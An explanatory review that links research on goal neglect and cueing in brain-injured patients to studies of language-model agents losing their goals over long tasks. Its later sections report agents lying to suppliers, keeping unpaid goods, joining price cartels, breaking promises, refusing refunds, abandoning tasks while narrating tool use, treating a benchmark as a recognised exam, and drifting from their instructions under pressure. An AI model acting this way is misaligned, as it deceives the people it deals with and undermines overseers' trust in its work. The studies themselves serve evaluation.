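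The interruptions made no clear difference to the seven patients with executive problems or to the 14 healthy people, although the researchers had expected them to make the patients worse. The patients were clearly worse than the healthy people at the multitasking. They did not lose their place when interrupted, but apparently they didn't use the break to reconsider how they were spending their time either. The same seems to be true of the interruptions in Smith's Hotel test. With only seven patients, a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

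An interruption may help patients only once they link it to their goal. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe a woman with a brain tumour who first practised with tones and then learned to treat ordinary distractions at work as signals to stop and restate what she was doing. She returned to her job. This is a single case, but the distractions had presumably been there before the training, which suggests that they weren't enough on their own.

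### What a benefit from a cue proves

A patient who does better with a tone may still have the original fault, because the tone may be replacing the faulty process that should make the patient think about the goal. The improvement therefore narrows down where the fault is but doesn't show that the tone has repaired it. To find out whether it has, researchers have to test the patients again without cues.

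The benefit of the tones doesn't show whether the reactivation account, the gateway hypothesis or goal neglect is correct, since all three predict it. The tones might also help just by making a tired patient more alert. Giving the same tones with and without the hint about overall aims would help to separate the effect of alertness from the other explanations.

Healthy people might also benefit from the tones, since they too divide their time unevenly on the Hotel test. Only a larger benefit in patients would show that the tones compensate for something lost to the injury.

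### Telling patients when to switch

As a more explicit cue, an examiner can tell patients when to switch. In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000) gave the test to 46 people with damage to a single area of the brain, and increased the help in stages. The patients first sorted 128 cards in the standard way. Before the next 64, the examiner named the three possible rules. During the last 64, the examiner also announced every change of rule, without saying what the new rule was.

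Patients with damage to the outer or upper inner parts of the frontal lobes still did much worse than healthy people after being told the rules. Many of them had already worked out the rules and said them aloud. When the examiner announced the rule changes, these patients completed more than twice as many runs of ten correct sorts as in the previous stage, though they still tended to do worse than the other patients. Stuss and colleagues conclude that most frontal patients have the knowledge but have trouble using it.

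Practice probably accounts for some of this gain, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and had sorted 192 cards before the announcements began. These patients also failed the standard test, so they do not have strategy application disorder in Burgess's sense.

Ten other patients had damage to the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, which overlaps with Tranel's ventromedial region. They did as well as healthy people on the standard version, but once they were told the three rules, they more often dropped a correct rule after several right answers. They did this 1.7 times on average in the first 128 cards and 2.6 times in the next 64, about three times the rate per card. With the announcements, the problem mostly disappeared. Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made these patients reflect on something they had been doing automatically. Telling a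 patient more about a task can therefore make performance worse, even when a prompt at the right moment helps.

### Goal Management Training

An examiner cannot follow a patient around announcing each switch, so therapists try to teach patients to prompt themselves. The best-known programme is Goal Management Training, which Ian Robertson developed in 1996 from Duncan's theory of goal neglect. Levine, Robertson and colleagues (2000), in *Rehabilitation of executive functioning*, illustrate the problem with a woman who starts tidying her flat for visitors, finds an unanswered letter, and spends an hour replying to it. The training has five steps:

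1. Stop and attend to what is going on.
2. Define the main task.
3. List the steps it requires.
4. Learn the steps.
5. While working, check whether the result matches the goal. If it doesn't, go back to the first step.

The woman with the letter needs the fifth step most, but she has to remember to take it, which is what these patients find difficult.

Levine and colleagues tested a one-hour version on 30 people three to four years after a head injury. Half got the training, and the other half practised reading and tracing mirror-reversed material. Before and after, everyone did three paper tasks: marking words in a text according to three rules, sorting people on a list by age and sex, and answering questions about a seating plan. The trained group's accuracy improved relative to the other group's on the first two tasks. On the sorting task, the trained group's median number of errors fell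 from six to zero.

Both groups had practised the word-marking and seating tasks during their sessions, so only the sorting task shows that the training carried over to something new. The trial is good evidence that an hour's training can make people more careful, but all three tasks were structured tests, so it doesn't show that they can divide an afternoon between errands.

The same paper describes K.F., a 35-year-old woman who had trouble cooking after encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. She learned the five steps and used them with a reusable checklist, ticking off each part of a recipe as she finished it. She reported problems with eight of ten recipes before training and one of ten three months afterwards. Some of this improvement may have been natural recovery, since she had been ill only months before. Across the two later diaries, she had problems with one of the 14 recipes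 on which she used the checklist or told herself to stop and think, and with three of the six on which she used neither. But she chose when to use them, and may have skipped them on days when she was already doing badly.

Longer training has had mixed results. In a review of 12 studies, Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe a seven-week version that Levine's group tested in 2011. Afterwards the patients broke fewer rules on a tower puzzle than a control group did, but they reported no fewer problems in daily life, and their Hotel scores got worse relative to the controls. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend the training on its own.

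Goal management training worked better when programmes combined it with other help, particularly if patients chose personal goals and practised on real activities. In a trial by Spikman and colleagues, for instance, patients who learned goal management and problem solving resumed more of their earlier work, social life and leisure than patients who did computer exercises. Everyone did an open-ended office task only once, after treatment, so that nobody could do well by remembering it. But both groups made similar progress towards the goals they had set themselves, so setting a goal may help even without training in how to reach it.

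The review also found that programmes that helped patients in everyday life did not beat the control treatments on standard neuropsychological tests. It found no clear effect on the Hotel test or the Multiple Errands Test from some programmes that raised scores on those standard tests. With so few studies, this pattern could be chance, but it is a reason to distrust any treatment that has been shown to improve only short-test scores.

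*Effectiveness of goal management training in improving executive functions* (Stamenova and Levine, 2019) combined results from 19 groups, about 300 people. Only about half had brain injuries, and the rest included older adults and people with addictions. The average gain was 0.23 standard deviations on executive tests and 0.30 on more lifelike tasks. A gain of 0.30 would move an average person to about the 62nd percentile of the group. Ratings by patients and people who knew them also improved, but those gains were no longer significant at follow-up. Programmes with more hours of training tended to produce larger gains on the tests.

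These effects are small, and the true ones may be smaller. Adjusting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results reduced the figure for executive tests to 0.14. Levine also helped develop the training, which his institution sells.

### Eight texts a day

The largest test of content-free reminders in daily life is a trial by Gracey, Fish and colleagues (2017), *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*. They randomly assigned 74 people with brain injuries to three weeks of brief goal management training with reminders, or to a control treatment. The training group learned over two sessions to connect the word "STOP" with reviewing their intentions, then got eight texts with that word at random times each working day. The control group learned about brain injury, played Tetris, and got eight texts a day telling them to ignore the message.

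After three weeks, the control group received the training and texts, and the first group received nothing further. Participants kept a diary of what they intended to do and whether they did it. They also had to phone an answering machine at set times, which gave the researchers a score that didn't depend on the diary.

The 59 people who finished achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their intentions while they were getting the training and texts (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). For someone with ten intentions a day, that is about one more every three days. They improved by 7 points on the phone calls. But when Gracey and colleagues compared everyone as originally assigned, including those who dropped out, the groups differed by only 1 point at the end of the first three weeks, which was not significant.

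The first analysis measures how each person changed, so it largely removes the differences between organised and disorganised people. The second leaves those differences in. Its confidence interval runs from −9 to 11, which easily includes a gain of 3.7, so it can't confirm the benefit or rule it out. Dropouts are not the main reason for the discrepancy, since the first-phase difference was also small (1.4 points) among people who finished. The first analysis may still overstate the benefit of the texts, because the people who had them first went on to get no messages or sessions, and some of the apparent benefit could come from the attention they lost.

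Even the more favourable figure is modest compared with the Hotel result. In the Hotel test, all the jobs are on the desk and a patient can act on a reminder at once. A text at eleven o'clock may remind someone of a call due at three, but they have to remember it again four hours later. By design, trial participants received no texts within half an hour of a scheduled call. Many also found it hard to state their intentions precisely, and a reminder to review vague goals is not much use.

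The patients did not improve on the Hotel test or verbal fluency, which they took without cues. The texts may have helped them act on their intentions, but they showed no sign of having learned to do without the texts. A longer programme might achieve more. *A Naturalistic Intervention to Promote Executive Functions in Primary School Children* summarises a 2016 trial by Tornås and colleagues that combined full goal management training with "STOP" texts and found its strongest effects six months later. That trial could not separate the effect of the texts from that of the training.

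### Does a strategy carry over to new goals?

Therapists want patients to use a strategy on problems that nobody has practised with them. *Comparing the CO-OP Approach to Usual Occupational Therapy for Adults* (Dawson, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 87 people, on average more than five years after a brain injury. Each person chose at least five everyday goals, and therapists worked with them on three. One group learned to set a goal, make a plan, carry it out and check the result, while a therapist asked questions and avoided supplying answers. The other group had ordinary occupational therapy.

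Right after treatment, the strategy group rated their performance higher than the other group did on both trained and untrained goals, but the evidence for the untrained goals is fragile. On those goals, the strategy group's ratings rose by 1.36 points on a ten-point scale, and the other group's rose by 1.25. The strategy group had started almost a point higher, and its advantage was significant only in an analysis that adjusted for starting scores. The adjustment is standard, but a clear effect should depend less on it.

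The strategy group also had more therapy, averaging 14.5 sessions against 8.1, and the participants themselves judged how they were doing. At the three-month follow-up, the strategy group was still ahead on the goals it had practised. On untrained goals, the groups no longer differed significantly, and the average gain in performance was slightly larger after ordinary therapy.

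## Do language model agents that pass short tests fail over long episodes?

Some agents show a gap that looks like the patients'. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and uses its title to mean the difference between what a model can do in one step and what it can reliably finish over many. It describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from their goal.

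A low score on a long task doesn't establish such a gap, because long tasks may also contain harder steps. The best evidence comes from tasks that repeat steps the model can clearly do, for long enough to see whether it keeps doing them. Models have also improved so fast that a breakdown seen in early 2025 may no longer occur.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It looks up wholesalers, orders by email, waits a few days for delivery, sets prices and collects the cash. It instructs a second agent to do the physical work, such as restocking. Customers buy less when prices are high and more at weekends. The run ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

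Every morning the agent got a notice of the previous day's sales and any new email, and if it stopped using its tools, it got a standard message to continue. Apart from these prompts, it decided for itself what to do next. A run could last 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could save notes and look them up.

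Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times. Some of the results, with net worth counted as cash plus unsold stock:

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
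| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The most informative result is how much the same model varied between runs. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, but in its worst it sold nothing. It made a profit in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did so in four. A model that can run the business well for months can do each job involved, so difficulty alone cannot explain the runs that collapsed.

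The human comparison is much weaker. One person with no practice played for five hours and reached day 67, whereas o3-mini's runs lasted up to 222 simulated days, so the person had less time to make money. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary less than the models, but they base this mainly on one participant's belief that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

Net worth can also hide a breakdown. An agent that does nothing loses only the $2 daily fee, and Sonnet's lowest result, $476, is 12 days' fees below the starting balance. Someone who saw only that figure might think the business had started slowly, when the agent had abandoned it.

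### How the runs broke down

The trouble usually began on the morning a delivery was expected. The agent had the date from the supplier's email and acted as if the goods had already come, though they could arrive later in the day, so its attempt to restock failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent started trying to fix it and often never returned to selling drinks.

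Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Sonnet treated the rule about ten days of unpaid fees as a rule about ten days without sales. It emailed an executive team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It replied to the standard message to continue by writing that the business was dead and was now a matter for law enforcement.

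Other models broke down differently. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote sentences about using its tools instead of using them, and kept this up for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery only once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money without sending them. It emailed the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second.

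A few runs recovered. About 245 messages into one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it began writing about itself as a character in a story. The character went back to an old delivery email, which the agent had been able to read all along, and noticed the date. The agent then had the machine restocked and made some sales.

Even the better models used their tools less as the days went by. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended: Sonnet after 82% of the simulated days, o3-mini after 80% and Haiku after 13%. These averages combine runs that declined late with runs in which sales never really began, so they don't show when a run typically failed.

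### The same business in 2026

The best current models no longer decline like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The business is also harder to run, because suppliers may cheat or close down, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds. Models are scored on their bank balance at the end of the year. In results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs found that the leading models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

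The runs also seem more consistent. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either side of GPT-6 Astra's average. Even if that is a standard error, single runs would typically differ from the average by only about 15%, so a year in which the agent sold nothing would be unlikely. Part of the improvement may come from the harness, because the new version has better tools for notes and reminders.

GPT-6 Astra still earned only a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn in the year, according to the blog dvmblog (2026). That figure is a calculation rather than a real person's score. An agent could also fall short of it by bargaining badly all year, which would show poor business sense rather than drift.

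Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, seems to be an example of an agent that passes short tests but fails over a long episode. It came 12th on a benchmark in which agents run a vending machine for a year, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The agent recognised the benchmark and recalled details of the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A strong model can therefore do badly on a long test for reasons that have little to do with the test's length.

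Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own companies and try to make a profit with real money. Early entries include Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. New companies often lose money at first, so we can't yet tell from these figures whether the agents can keep one going.

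### Holding a goal under pressure

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) directly measured whether an agent kept to its goal, which a bank balance can't show because the agent might have made the money by ignoring its instructions. The agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and its instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter of trading. News articles and emails give the agent reasons to pursue a competing goal. For example, a pension fund might complain about low profits. No message directly tells the agent to change its goal.

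The drift score compares how the agent invests with and without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Zero means no drift and 1 is the maximum.

When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted from it over 30 steps. Scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, both scored above 0.9 on the profit goal. When the instructions added that this was the "one and only goal", the drift mostly disappeared. The agents may have taken the emails as evidence of what their employer now wanted. A human manager might do the same, so it is debatable whether all of this is drift.

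In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. It got no signal to switch, so it had to check the fund's size and act on what was in effect a delayed intention. The forceful wording wasn't enough to prevent drift here. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps, and drift increased with the length of that phase in every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. In 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, it never drifted in what it bought, and it was only slightly slow to sell its old stocks.

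The models' errors were more often omissions than wrong actions. Agents that bought the right stocks after the switch still failed to sell the wrong ones they already held, though they had been instructed to. At the end, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that differed from its instructions, whereas the people with goal neglect could still state the rule they were breaking.

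Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced the report to the FBI, so a model can keep to a goal almost perfectly in one long task and lose track of what it is doing in another. The trading task is shorter and requires the same few decisions each quarter. Arike and colleagues consider it too simple to measure drift in models that good, and advise against using it to compare later models.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

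In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) made the same test harder by changing what the agent reads before it starts. They first repeated the original version with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of them kept to the profit goal over 30 steps of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

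They then gave each newer model a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had the model continue for ten more steps with the goal still in the instructions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, mostly continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

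The version with a change of goal was harder still. After a 32-step first phase and ten more steps by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had taken over. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because they instructed the agent to use its whole budget, including what it already held. Their score is therefore stricter than one based only on new purchases.

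An agent's own history can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agents' instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. They sent the agents no message about the change, but the new goal was in the instructions at every later step. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

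The results depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while news of deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions for 45 steps, though many people would rather they hadn't. Nearly all returned to the instructions after taking over runs in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The emergency room task had only five runs per condition and a much simpler set of choices than the trading task, so we can't tell which difference between the tasks made recovery easier.

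All the handovers under pressure in the trading task started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so something peculiar to that run may have affected the results. The models are also older than those at the top of the vending leaderboard. Still, 30 successful steps from a clean start were a poor guide to what a model would do after taking over a run that another agent had mishandled. This matters because long projects often involve handovers from one agent to another.

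### Profit and conduct

Andon Labs also studies how its vending agents behave, separately from what they earn. For *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it ran each of the three models through a simulated year six times, then had them compete at one location in four more games. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

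| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

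The most profitable model never lied, but the second most profitable did, so profit has no simple relationship to honesty. An evaluation that reported only the balance would not show which models lied.

It is less clear that the misconduct is related to the length of the run. As early as day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00. On day 200 of a different run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and said the results were what a previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so they don't show whether lies become more common as the year goes on.

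Most of these lies are not drift either, because the agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given. Its instructions say that it will be judged only on its bank balance, and a made-up quote can raise that balance. In the day 6 case, the new supplier matched the false price.

Broken promises look more like the failures in long tasks. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the machines share a minimum price, then soon sold below it. An agent could break a promise because it had lost track of it or because breaking it was profitable, and the sale looks the same either way. The test for lies deals with this problem for false statements. A similar test for promises would have to check whether the promise was still in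 the context window when the agent broke it.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts tasks of very different lengths on a single scale by timing human experts on each one. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

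METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Growth has probably been faster since. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of the tasks and few were long enough to show its limit.

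METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts the Opus 4.6 figure by 40%, to roughly seven hours. Errors in the human completion times could bias the best models' horizons upwards by about another 30%, though METR thinks the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The growth in horizons over several years is much larger than these corrections.

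In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

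A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent's episode lasts. An agent might finish the same work in a fraction of that time. Tasks that take people longer are usually also harder, so a model that fails at 20-hour tasks may have drifted during the episode, or it may have reached a step that it couldn't do in a five-minute test either.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

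OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its agents did on real research tasks inside the company. In October 2026 they completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate at checking on training runs but a 75% failure rate at writing complex inference code, which runs finished models for users.

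The doubling since March is hard to interpret exactly because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The figures would understate the progress if researchers assign harder work as they come to trust the agents, which they may, and would overstate it if researchers learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

On these tasks the agents succeed about half the time at a length of two to four hours. Early in the year, Opus 4.6 had already reached the same success rate at about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The models differ, and a researcher who knows the company's code may work faster than the people METR timed. Still, the gap suggests that agents manage shorter stretches of everyday research than of well-specified benchmark work.

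Longer tasks more often need a person to step in. In September, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported OpenAI's finding that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Without that help, the agents would have completed fewer than half as many. OpenAI had just announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which its September report defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a researcher a few days. The people directing such a system still do some of what the examiner does in a structured test.

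### Is there still a gap?

The gap between short tests and long episodes has shrunk a great deal for episodes of the length at which models failed in early 2025. The strongest evidence is that the leading vending agents stayed steadily active through a whole simulated year, in a harder business and with more messages than in the runs where Sonnet and o3-mini collapsed. Newer models also keep to a goal through 30 steps of pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift from it.

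The failure has partly moved to longer tasks, as the interventions at OpenAI suggest. But any agent will fail at some length, so we would see this shift whether the remaining failures came from drift or just from harder work. Success rates by task length can't separate the two. The handover experiments come closer, because they give the same model the same kind of decision with a clean history and with a bad one. Several models that looked reliable with a clean history still did much worse with a bad one.

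Some of the remaining failures may not depend on length. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, even though this task can be short and doesn't require remembering to do something later. Models seem to have difficulty with work where no program can check the answer, and open-ended tasks contain a lot of it.

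## What makes agents drift, and what keeps them on task?

An agent can pass short tests and fail long tasks without any weakness specific to long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability p^n. At p = 0.999, that is 98% for 20 steps and 37% for 1,000.

| Chance of getting a step right | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | Half-life in steps |
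|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 6,931 |

The half-life is the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%, and it equals ln(0.5)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that once p is high, tiny gains in it make much longer tasks possible. A short test can easily miss such gains. On a hundred 20-step tests, the second agent in the table would fail about two and the third probably none, but the third is more than twice as likely to finish 1,000 steps.

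This null explanation would be wrong if the error rate rose as a run went on, if one error made the next more likely, or if agents failed mainly when they had to decide for themselves to switch tasks.

The assumption that any mistake ruins the task is too strict. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. The agents later repaired about 62% of these errors, not counting the one decisive error in each run. The arithmetic still works if we count only the errors that an agent fails to repair, but p then depends on both how rarely the agent makes mistakes and how well it notices them.

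### Does the risk stay constant?

Toby Ord applied the idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using human working time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person. He offered this as a baseline for identifying where agents depart from a constant risk.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, that lets the risk of failure change during a task. A k of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower k means it falls. Every model's k was below 1, and most were around 0.6. If the risk really falls, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant risk predicts, whereas drift would make them do worse.

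Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of the tasks have a 1% risk of failure each minute and the other half 10%. The agent would complete 63% of ten-minute tasks and 34% of 40-minute tasks, almost all of the latter from the safer half. If every task had the same constant risk, and the agent still completed 63% of ten-minute tasks, it would complete only about 15% of 40-minute tasks. The risk therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within every task.

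Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed on two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a similar two-hour task. If the risk rises with time, it is higher in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so two short successes are more likely than one long one.

In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose risk clearly falls. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the risk seems to rise. The results from the newer release are less clear. A similar analysis found a rising risk in three of five models, but in none of ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The results also depend on several assumptions that researchers can't check with these data. Even a real rise might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for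 people. To rule that out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Do errors breed errors?

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which every step is equally hard. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model got one word and added its number to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. All except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

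Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition against the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they made more errors when the history contained more. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training, because a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

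The null explanation is wrong for these models because their errors are not independent. Making the models larger didn't help. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning never referred back to those answers, which may be why reasoning protected the models.

An agent's earlier work is harder to ignore when the agent has to build on it. This may be why, in the trading task, reasoning only partly protected models that inherited a run that had already drifted.

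A good fit to p^n doesn't prove a constant error rate either. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on tasks such as keeping account balances and following a hidden chain of links. Of three possible curves for the decline, p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Yet in long runs, accuracy on single steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Some of that fall may come from mistakes carried forward, since one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong.

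One early mistake can also ruin a run even if the agent makes no new ones because of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, which was reasonable given what it believed.

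This seems to be common. In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through and showed up much later. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the mistaken belief, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and it was told to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favours early steps. But the results are still a reason not to assume that a fault began shortly before it showed up.

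Some failures originate outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one agent system and found that 26 had ended when a provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Is a full context window to blame?

Long tasks also involve a lot of text, so agents might fail just because they have too much to read. Chen and colleagues criticise the literature for confusing long tasks with long contexts, since a harness can keep the context short during a long task by summarising. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when their vending agents broke down and when the context window filled up.

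Mittal separated the effect of the number of steps from that of history length by giving models the same number of steps with either the full history or a shortened one. Success fell faster with the shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 with the full history.

Sinha and colleagues found the opposite with one of their models, which kept going longer when it was given only its most recent turns. In their task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so older turns can only do harm. Mittal suggests that shortening the history removed the models' own earlier reasoning, which they still needed. Cutting the history removes both old mistakes and useful work, so whether it helps depends on the task.

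### Do agents fail when they have to switch?

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that planning and memory errors came to dominate as tasks got longer. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. Their finding contradicts the null explanation, which predicts that longer tasks will produce more failures of the same kinds.

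This is only weak evidence against the null explanation, because the longer tasks also required more planning and memory. It also doesn't settle whether switching is the problem. The researchers lengthened some tasks by adding steps and others by joining several independent jobs, which requires switching between them. But they mostly added steps to the operating system and database tasks and joined jobs in the web and robot tasks, so any difference between the two methods could be due to the kind of task.

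The trading task comes closer, because in one version the agent has to detect on its own when to change goals. Menon and colleagues also ran this version with newer models from a clean start. The models consistently detected when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards. However, Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably, which they had not done with a single goal.

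So some models do have more trouble when a task includes a switch. But the switch also required them to sell what they had bought earlier, and the single-goal version didn't. Since the models recognised the new goal, they probably had trouble acting on it rather than noticing that it was time to switch.

### Asking the agent for the rule

When an agent edits a program it was told to leave alone, the rule may have disappeared from its context window, or it may still be there but not affect what the agent does. The agent may also mention the rule in its reasoning and break it anyway. These failures look the same from outside but need different fixes.

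A recall probe helps to tell them apart. The researcher copies the episode at the moment of the breach, asks the copy to state its rules, and then lets it carry on with the task. The likely results are:

| What went wrong | Is the rule in the context window? | Can the agent state it? | What happens after the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was lost | No | No, except by guessing | It keeps breaking the rule |
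| The rule was there but not retrieved | Yes | Yes | It starts following the rule |
| The rule was retrieved but not acted on | Yes | Yes | It keeps breaking the rule |

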